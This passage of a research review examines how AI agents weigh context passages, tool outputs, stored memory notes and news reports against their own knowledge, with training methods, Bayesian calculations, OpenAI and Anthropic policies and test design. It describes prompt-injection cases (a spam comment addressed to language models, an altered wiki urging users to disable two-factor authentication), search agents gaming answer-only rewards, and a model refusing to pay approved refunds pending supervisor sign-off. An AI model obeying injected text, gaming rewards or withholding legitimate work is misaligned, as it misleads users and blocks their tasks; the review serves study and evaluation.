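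1. Suppose two answers written with the passage are wrong and two written from memory are right. The rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.
2. The answers from the passage get an advantage of −1 and those from memory +1.
3. Training then makes the remembered answer more likely when the passage is present.

When the passage is right and memory is wrong, answers from the passage get positive advantages and remembered answers get negative ones. The method multiplies these negative advantages by a factor that can fall to 0.01, so that the model doesn't unlearn how to fall back on memory. In training on ConFiQA, where half of the passages were false, the factor reached that minimum within eight steps.

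The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary reinforcement learning used the same training passages.

| Passage and question | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, one step | 74.4 | 80.0 | 80.9 |
| True, several steps | 65.7 | 77.6 | 75.1 |
| False, one step | 11.3 | 26.0 | 29.4 |
| False, several steps | 13.5 | 26.9 | 43.9 |

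On one-step questions, most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning, presumably because the training included false passages and rewarded correct answers. Even so, the model would have done slightly better with no passage, since it had answered 32.3 percent of those questions correctly from memory before training. Knowledgeable-R1 helped more on questions that needed several steps. Among those the model could answer from memory, it resisted the false passage 89.6 percent of the time after training with Knowledgeable-R1, compared with 57.6 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning.

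The results show a small loss of accuracy when passages are accurate, although the study reports none. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy on true passages with several steps fell by 2.5 points for Qwen and 4.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The added resistance to false passages justifies that loss if half of all passages are false, but may not if few are. Giving more weight to answers written with the passage in context eliminated the loss and kept most of the resistance.

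### Training against both errors

A model can also learn to distrust its context too much. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) wrote four versions of each of 1,000 reasoning questions. One version had no added text, and the other three added a hint towards a wrong answer, a hint towards the right one, or an irrelevant remark. The hints were presented as text such as a search snippet, a forum reply or a note from an answer key.

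Their method, SCOPE, trains a model on preference pairs, each containing a preferred reply and a rejected one. The researchers looked for questions that a model answered correctly without a hint but incorrectly after a misleading one. They paired the correct reply with the misled one and trained the model to prefer the correct one in all four versions. The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama 3.2 3B.

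| Version of the model | No hint | Wrong hint | Right hint | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.0 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 71.1 |
| Trained on wrong hints only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 |
| SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 |

The model trained only on wrong hints did worse with a correct hint than with none. It seems to have learned to avoid whatever the hint suggested, much as Goyal and colleagues' model lost accuracy on genuine passages after training on altered ones. It would have scored slightly above SCOPE on a test that used only misleading hints. The same training did much less harm to Qwen3-4B, which lost under 3 points with correct hints, so the amount of harm depends on the model.

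The preferred reply in SCOPE's training pairs is the same in all four versions, so a model could learn to produce it by ignoring the added text. The results suggest this did not happen, since a correct hint still raised Llama's accuracy by 8 points over no hint. But the pairs come from questions the model could already answer, so they give it little practice at accepting a correction.

The strongest models in the study have the same problem to a lesser degree. A wrong hint overturned 10.5 percent of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 12.0 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's. The figure was 31.5 percent for the original Llama, and SCOPE reduced it to 20.6 percent.

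### Methods for agents and their tools

An agent chooses what to look up, so its training has to cover the search as well as the answer. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) points out that search agents rewarded only for correct answers can succeed by checking a few of a question's conditions and guessing the rest. It adds a reward for reasoning that covers the whole question and rests on evidence the agent found. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that search tools make agents severely overconfident in their answers, while tools that verify a result help ground them. Agents trained with a local search tool to state their confidence more accurately kept the benefit on noisier web searches. Neither paper directly tests agents on false results, where Yang and colleagues got only limited or inconsistent gains from further training and steering.

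In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open models that solve mathematics problems by reasoning and running code. In 40 to 60 percent of the wrong solutions, the model's reasoning contradicted the code's output, and the model usually stuck with its reasoning. For example, one problem asked for the square of the smallest distance between a curve and the origin. The code correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18. Ignoring correct outputs accounted for at least 15 percent of the errors for every model and question set they analyzed.

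Their remedy needs no training. The software measures how confidently the model wrote its code, using the highest probability *pᵢ* at each of the *n* tokens:

C = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

If *C* reaches a threshold, the software inserts a message telling the model to accept the result and answer. Otherwise, the message tells it to use the result to reconsider its reasoning and code. Across eight models and five sets of problems, this method raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points. The largest gain was for a 32-billion-parameter model, which rose from 61.7 to 69.2 percent. The method also tended to shorten solutions, since a model that accepts a correct result can stop working.

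The threshold is useful because the interpreter works and most mistakes are in the code. *C* measures only the model's confidence in the code it wrote, so it cannot detect a faulty tool. In the 491 case, the code for such a simple sum would probably have scored high, and the software would have prompted the model to report 492.

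## How much a new observation should count

In the rigged sum, trusting the tool would have given the wrong answer, 492. Whether it is still wise to trust such a tool depends on how often the tool and the model make mistakes. Bayes' rule turns those error rates into odds. For a claim H and an observation E, its odds form is:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [ P(H) / P(not H) ] × [ P(E | H) / P(E | not H) ]

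P(H) / P(not H) is the prior odds, the model's odds for the claim H before the observation E. P(E | H) / P(E | not H) is the likelihood ratio, or how much more likely the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the observation is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

Suppose a model gets a certain kind of sum right 98 percent of the time, and its code tool gets it right 99.99 percent of the time. On one sum they disagree, and exactly one of them is right. The prior odds that the model is right are 0.98/0.02, or 49 to 1. If the model is right, the tool has made an error, which has a probability of 0.0001. If the model is wrong, the tool is right, which has a probability of 0.9999. The new odds are 49 × 0.0001/0.9999, or about 1 to 204, which strongly favours the tool. If the tool were right only 90 percent of the time, the new odds would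 be 49 × 0.1/0.9, or more than 5 to 1 in favour of the model.

The same calculation in counts:

| Out of a million sums | Tool right 99.99% of the time | Tool right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model is wrong | 19,998 | 18,000 |
| Only the tool is wrong | 98 | 98,000 |
| Both are wrong | 2 | 2,000 |

With the better tool, a model that always kept its own answer would be right in 98 of these disagreements and wrong in 19,998. The testers rigged the tool to create a case like one of the 98, so a model could answer correctly in the test by following a bad policy. An agent that accepted the tool's output and reported 492 would have been wrong in the test, but with an ordinary code tool, accepting the output would be right far more often than keeping its own answer.

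The calculation assumes that the model and the tool make errors independently. That assumption often fails when the model writes the code. If the model misreads the problem, its code may contain the same misreading, and the tool will then return the wrong answer the model expected. The 99.99 percent figure has to cover the code as well as the interpreter. Running the code again can catch a random fault, but a bug will produce 492 every time. Working out the sum in writing is a more independent check.

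### Several reports or one report repeated

Independence matters even more when an agent reads several news reports. Suppose a model puts the odds of an event like Maduro's capture at 1,000 to 1 against before reading any reports, and a given outlet would report the event with a probability of 50 percent if it had happened and 1 percent if it had not. One report multiplies the odds of the event by 50, to 20 to 1 against. Three independent reports multiply them by 50³, or 125,000, to 125 to 1 in favour. If all three outlets copied one wire story, their reports count as one, and the odds are still 20 to 1 against.

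An agent usually doesn't know which of these it is looking at. If there is a probability *c* that the three reports share a source, their combined likelihood ratio is:

[ 0.5c + 0.5³(1 − c) ] / [ 0.01c + 0.01³(1 − c) ]

| Chance of a shared source | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds that the event happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 125,000 | 125 to 1 in favour |
| 1% | 1,275 | 1.3 to 1 in favour |
| 50% | 62 | 16 to 1 against |
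| 100% | 50 | 20 to 1 against |

Even a 1 percent chance of copying removes most of the weight that extra reports add. Three outlets would independently invent the same story only once in a million times, so if all three reports are false, a shared mistake is a much more likely explanation. An agent may learn more by tracing where the reports came from than by finding a fourth. In Yang and colleagues' search test, the passages agreed because one model had written the false answer into all of them, so their agreement was worthless as evidence.

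### What the rule does not supply

An agent rarely knows how reliable its tools are. A scaffold could record how often a tool's results were correct when checked, but a single accuracy rate would hide differences between kinds of question. For example, a search engine may be excellent for finding out who a country's head of government is but poor for finding prices in small shops.

The agent also needs an accurate estimate of its own reliability, because a miscalibrated model can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reject a good document. In ClashEval, Llama 3 gave its answers about names an average probability of 77 percent, which implies odds of more than 3 to 1 that they were right. Only about one in six was correct, so the odds should have been about 5 to 1 against.

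The rule also gives only the probability that a claim is true, which doesn't help a user who is writing an alternate history. Even when the user wants the truth, the agent has to consider how much harm a mistake could do. With the 90 percent tool, the model's sum has about an 84 percent chance of being right, which may be enough for a pub quiz but not for a drug dose.

### Whether language models update this way

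ClashEval found an effect of confidence in the direction the rule predicts, but other experiments contradict the rule. Models changed their answers when passages were reordered or when one was repeated, although neither adds evidence.

In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) argue that such failures come from how developers build agents. An ideal agent would keep a belief, meaning a list of the possible states of the world with a probability for each. An ordinary language model agent has only a growing text and must work out again at every step what is likely. Two histories that justify the same belief can lead to different actions because their wording differs. The paper also describes agents that commit too early on ambiguous evidence, or become certain of the wrong explanation after one informative observation.

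Their remedy is a separate program that keeps the belief and shows the language model only that, without the history. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, it updates the belief *b* in two steps:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) · b̄(s′) / Σₛ″ Z(o | s″, a) · b̄(s″)

T is the probability that state *s* turns into state *s′*, and Z is the probability of the observation in a given state. The formula with T accounts for changes in the world since the last observation, and the formula with Z applies Bayes' rule to the new observation. An earlier version of the algorithm mistakenly left out the T step, which makes the belief wrong whenever the world can change.

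Chattopadhayay and Halder tested the program on a simulated attack on a computer network and on the Tiger problem, a standard puzzle in which an agent listens to work out which of two doors hides a tiger before opening one. With the program, agents got better results, their beliefs were better calibrated and their decisions were more consistent. The comparison agents included one that tracked its beliefs in ordinary language.

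The program needs T and Z in advance. Someone can write these down for a problem with two doors and a tiger, but not for the open web. Because the language model never receives the history, it also can't detect a warning sign that the designer left out of the list of states. The experiments therefore support using explicit beliefs in small, well-understood settings, but provide less evidence about how an ordinary search agent should weigh a page.

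### Context, reliability or instructions

Researchers who train models to be faithful to a passage, such as Shi and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, count the passage's answer as correct. The best argument for favoring the context over what the model learned in training is that operators, the businesses that build products on a model, must be able to correct it. A hospital that changes its dosing protocol can't edit the model's weights, so if the model still answers from the old protocol when given the new one, the hospital can't fix the problem. But the operator writes only part of the context. Much of the rest comes from web pages and tool results, and if the model always followed the context, a forged page could change its answers as easily as the hospital could.

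Wu and colleagues and the Belief-State Engine both treat a conflict as a question of reliability. Wu and colleagues keep whichever answer has the higher token probability. The argument for weighing reliability is accuracy, since it is the only one of these approaches that can accept a real price rise and also reject a misplaced decimal point without anyone saying in advance which has occurred. But it depends on numbers that the agent may not have, and an operator can't easily predict when the model will favor its own answer over the observation.

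A third view, which underlies Minder and colleagues' trained switch, is that the instruction should determine how much an observation counts. When a passage is false, a user who wants a summary needs a different answer from a user who wants the truth, and only the request distinguishes the two cases. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a related principle, the chain of command, which ranks instructions by their source to settle conflicts between them. But most requests don't specify which source of facts to use. An agent told to use the search tool, for example, has no guidance for when the search finds nothing. And a document may be wrong even if the user has told the agent to follow it.

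These views conflict less once an agent identifies what kind of question it is answering. The agent should use the instruction to determine whether the user wants the truth, a summary or a story. If the operator has the power to set the fact, as a shop does with its return period, the agent should follow the operator's text. For other facts about the world, it should weigh sources by their reliability. If it can't estimate that, checking further is usually better than guessing which source to believe.

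### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave. By default, it gives tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text no authority, so a model must treat any instructions in them as information. Instructions from OpenAI, the developer and the user do have authority, in descending order.

Having no authority is different from having no value as evidence. A tool's report that the grinder costs 58 dollars contains no instruction, so the rule gives a model no reason to disregard it. The distinction matters most when one piece of text contains both a factual claim and an instruction:

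| Text in the context | As evidence | As an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's tool returns "58 dollars" | Strong, unless the tool is faulty | Contains none |
| A search tool reports no reliable results and advises answering "unknown" | Good evidence that the index lacks the answer | No authority by default |
| A comment advertises a cryptocurrency and tells language models that it is not spam | Suggests that it is spam | No authority |
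| A project's AGENTS file says to run the tests before finishing | Describes how the project works | The user probably wants the agent to follow it |

Under a rule like OpenAI's, an agent could ignore the search tool's advice, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 usually did, but it would still have reason to tell the user that the search found nothing.

The AGENTS file has delegated authority, because a user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature implicitly asks it to respect the project's own instructions. OpenAI tells models to judge such instructions by where they came from. An AGENTS file in the current folder deserves more trust than a text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. The model should ignore clearly unrelated instructions, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask about those that could have serious side effects. Otherwise,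 it should make its best guess and "loudly call out the assumption and uncertainty in the final answer".

An assistant should not always follow a document's instructions, even when a user has delegated authority to the document. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has altered the page so that it tells readers to switch off two-factor authentication. The assistant should report the problem and ask for confirmation. It therefore has to weigh evidence about whether the page is genuine before deciding whether to obey. OpenAI recommends that developers supply enough information about each tool for the model to judge its trustworthiness. This information would also help in estimating the probabilities used in Bayes' rule.

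OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no later change to the rules on tool outputs, but the revision of August 18, 2026 clarifies how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. This helps only if the model can tell which premises are false, and ChatGPT wrongly treated Maduro's capture as a false premise.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgment. Most of the document sets out considerations for Claude to weigh, and Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough that it could work out any rules the company might write. Anthropic can also give Claude guidelines on specific matters, such as tool integrations.

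The two approaches differ in degree, because OpenAI also asks its models to use common sense about tool instructions. Its fixed ranking is easier to test from outside, since a tester can plant an instruction in a tool result and see whether the model follows it. A model that uses judgment may handle a partly correct document better, but outsiders will find its behaviour harder to predict. A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

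### When the observation is old

An observation can be accurate when an agent makes it and wrong by the time the agent uses it. If a fact has a probability *r* of changing each month, the probability that it is still unchanged after *t* months is:

(1 − r)ᵗ

If the grinder's price has a 5 percent chance of changing each month, a price recorded a year ago has a 54 percent chance of still being current. For a birthplace, the monthly chance of change is zero, so the age of the record makes no difference.

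Many agents now save notes between sessions, and the scaffold later places some of them in the context. Developers call this long-term memory, although it doesn't change the model's weights. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested whether agents act on such notes in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. On the hard tier, an early session established a value, such as an agreed refund, and a later session changed it. The agent then had to use the latest value without being told it again.

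In 55 test episodes, a system that searched by similarity of meaning retrieved notes that included the correct value. The agent, built on GPT-4.1 mini, acted on the value in 30 of these episodes and ignored it in the other 25, or 45 percent. Mishra and Mishra regard 45 percent as an upper bound because they counted a value as used only if it appeared in the agent's tool calls. A person who checked 100 episodes found seven in which the count had missed a value the agent used, typically in a different format.

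"Ignored" also covers agents that averaged the old and new values, asked about them or picked the old one. The retrieved notes often contained both values without showing which was newer. Choosing at random between two undated values would be right half the time, so a rate of 55 percent may reflect the missing dates more than a lack of attention.

Results for other ways of keeping notes support this. The table shows the range of success rates on the hard tier for GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 across the three kinds of work.

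| How the system keeps earlier information | Success on changed facts |
|---|---|
| Supplies the full transcripts in order | 100% |
| Rewrites a summary after each session | 80–100% |
| Overwrites entries in a store of facts | 70–100% |
| Retrieves similar notes, old and new | 30–95% |

An agent can also fail to use facts for reasons unrelated to their dates. In tasks that required several facts at once, none of which had changed, GPT-4.1 mini left at least one unused in up to half of the episodes, even with full transcripts. The rate depended on the kind of work. The model tended to act on the facts closest to the wording of the task.

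Claude Opus 4.8 failed for a different reason. In customer support, it succeeded in 75 percent of the hard-tier tests with full transcripts. It quoted the changed refund amounts but declined to pay them without a supervisor's approval, because the record of the change "traces back only to my own confirmation messages". This objection resembles the one about copied news reports, since an agent's confirmation of what a customer said is not a second source. Mishra and Mishra consider the refusal arguably correct for a real business, but they score it as a failure. They saw it in a small test of one kind of work, and Claude Sonnet 5 paid the refunds every time.

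Agents also have to decide whether to trust a note or look again. In *Recall or Recheck?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built ten simulated phones, each with more than a year of messages, appointments and files. The agent's notes stopped at a certain date, but the phone kept changing. Some of the 513 tasks needed records that survived only in the notes, some needed information on the phone, and some needed both. The agents did not know which kind of task they had been given. The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen3.8-Max with one of the note systems.

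| What the agent could search | All tasks | Needed old records | Needed both | Fact had changed since the notes | Other facts on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone only | 29.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.4 | 73.5 |
| Notes only | 18.1 | 32.0 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 21.4 |
| Both | 56.3 | 48.4 | 38.9 | 71.7 | 75.2 |

Outdated notes did little visible harm as long as Qwen could also search the phone. Qwen usually recognised when to look, and in tasks that required old records it searched both sources 98 to 99 percent of the time. Its main difficulty was finding all the records it needed. Most of the note systems had stored over 90 percent of the required records, but agents retrieved only about half of them even with the best system. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen the required records directly, its success rate rose to 79.3 percent.

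The age of the records had little effect, but in tasks that needed old records, success fell from 69.6 percent with at most seven of them to 19.6 percent with twelve or more. Telling agents simply to distrust old notes would therefore address the wrong problem.

A model can also give a stored note too much weight. In *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one note records that a user's school taught that the Great Wall is visible from space. The note is good evidence of what the school taught but poor evidence about the wall, because schools can repeat the claim whether or not it is true. Adding misleading notes of this kind lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on factual questions from 56.1 to 40.2 percent. The benchmark also includes questions on which the model should use a note, such as when recommending something that suits the user's current tastes, so a model can't do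 well on both kinds of question by always following its notes or always ignoring them.

### A fair test

A fair test needs the same balance. Take the shopping agent, which remembers a price of 45 dollars and has to order the grinder only if it costs less than 50. The tester would run the same request with different evidence:

| Evidence | Actual price | The tool returns | Good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
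| True and new | 58 dollars | 58 dollars | Does not order, and reports the price rise |
| True and familiar | 45 dollars | 45 dollars | Orders |
| False | 45 dollars | 450 dollars | Checks another source and mentions the conflict |
| Missing | 45 dollars | An error | Does not order on the remembered price, and says that it could not check |

The test includes the familiar price because an agent that never orders anything could otherwise appear appropriately cautious. In the run with a false price, the agent needs access to another source that shows 45 dollars. Otherwise, it would fail the test for believing the only evidence available.

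Before these runs, the tester asks the model for the price several times without the tool, to see which price it gives and how consistently. The tester must also ensure that the agent can't get the answer elsewhere. Wang and colleagues checked each task with all of its evidence, with none, and with selected records removed. Mishra and Mishra searched each final request for the value the agent was supposed to remember. They also gave credit only for changes made during that session, because agents had sometimes paid a refund before the test began.

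The results should report separately how often the agent keeps a wrong answer despite true evidence and how often it gives up a right answer for false evidence, which the override rate measures. Suppose agent A makes the first error in 5 percent of cases and the second in 60 percent, while agent B makes each in 20 percent. If the evidence is right in 90 percent of conflicts, A is wrong 10.5 percent of the time and B 20 percent. If the evidence is right in only half, A is wrong 32.5 percent of the time and B still 20 percent. The two are equally good when the evidence is right in about 73 percent of conflicts, so a single combined score would depend mostly on how many false results the tester chose to include.

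A tester can also check whether an agent weighs reliability by giving it the same sum twice with different records of the tool's accuracy. In one version, the tool was right in 9,999 of its last 10,000 calculations, and in the other it was right in 9,000. If the model is right 98 percent of the time unaided, it should favour the tool's answer in the first version and its own in the second. An agent that picks the same source both times has not used the record. The same method works for news, with three reports that cite separate witnesses in one version and the same wire story in the other.

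Besides checking the final answer, the tester should compare the log of tool calls and orders with what the agent told the user. The agent therefore needs to be able to reply with more than a number or a multiple-choice letter. The scoring also needs a category for an agent that finds the right value, explains why it doubts that value and asks before acting. Without that category, Claude Opus 4.8, which asked for a supervisor, gets the same mark as an agent that never read the note.
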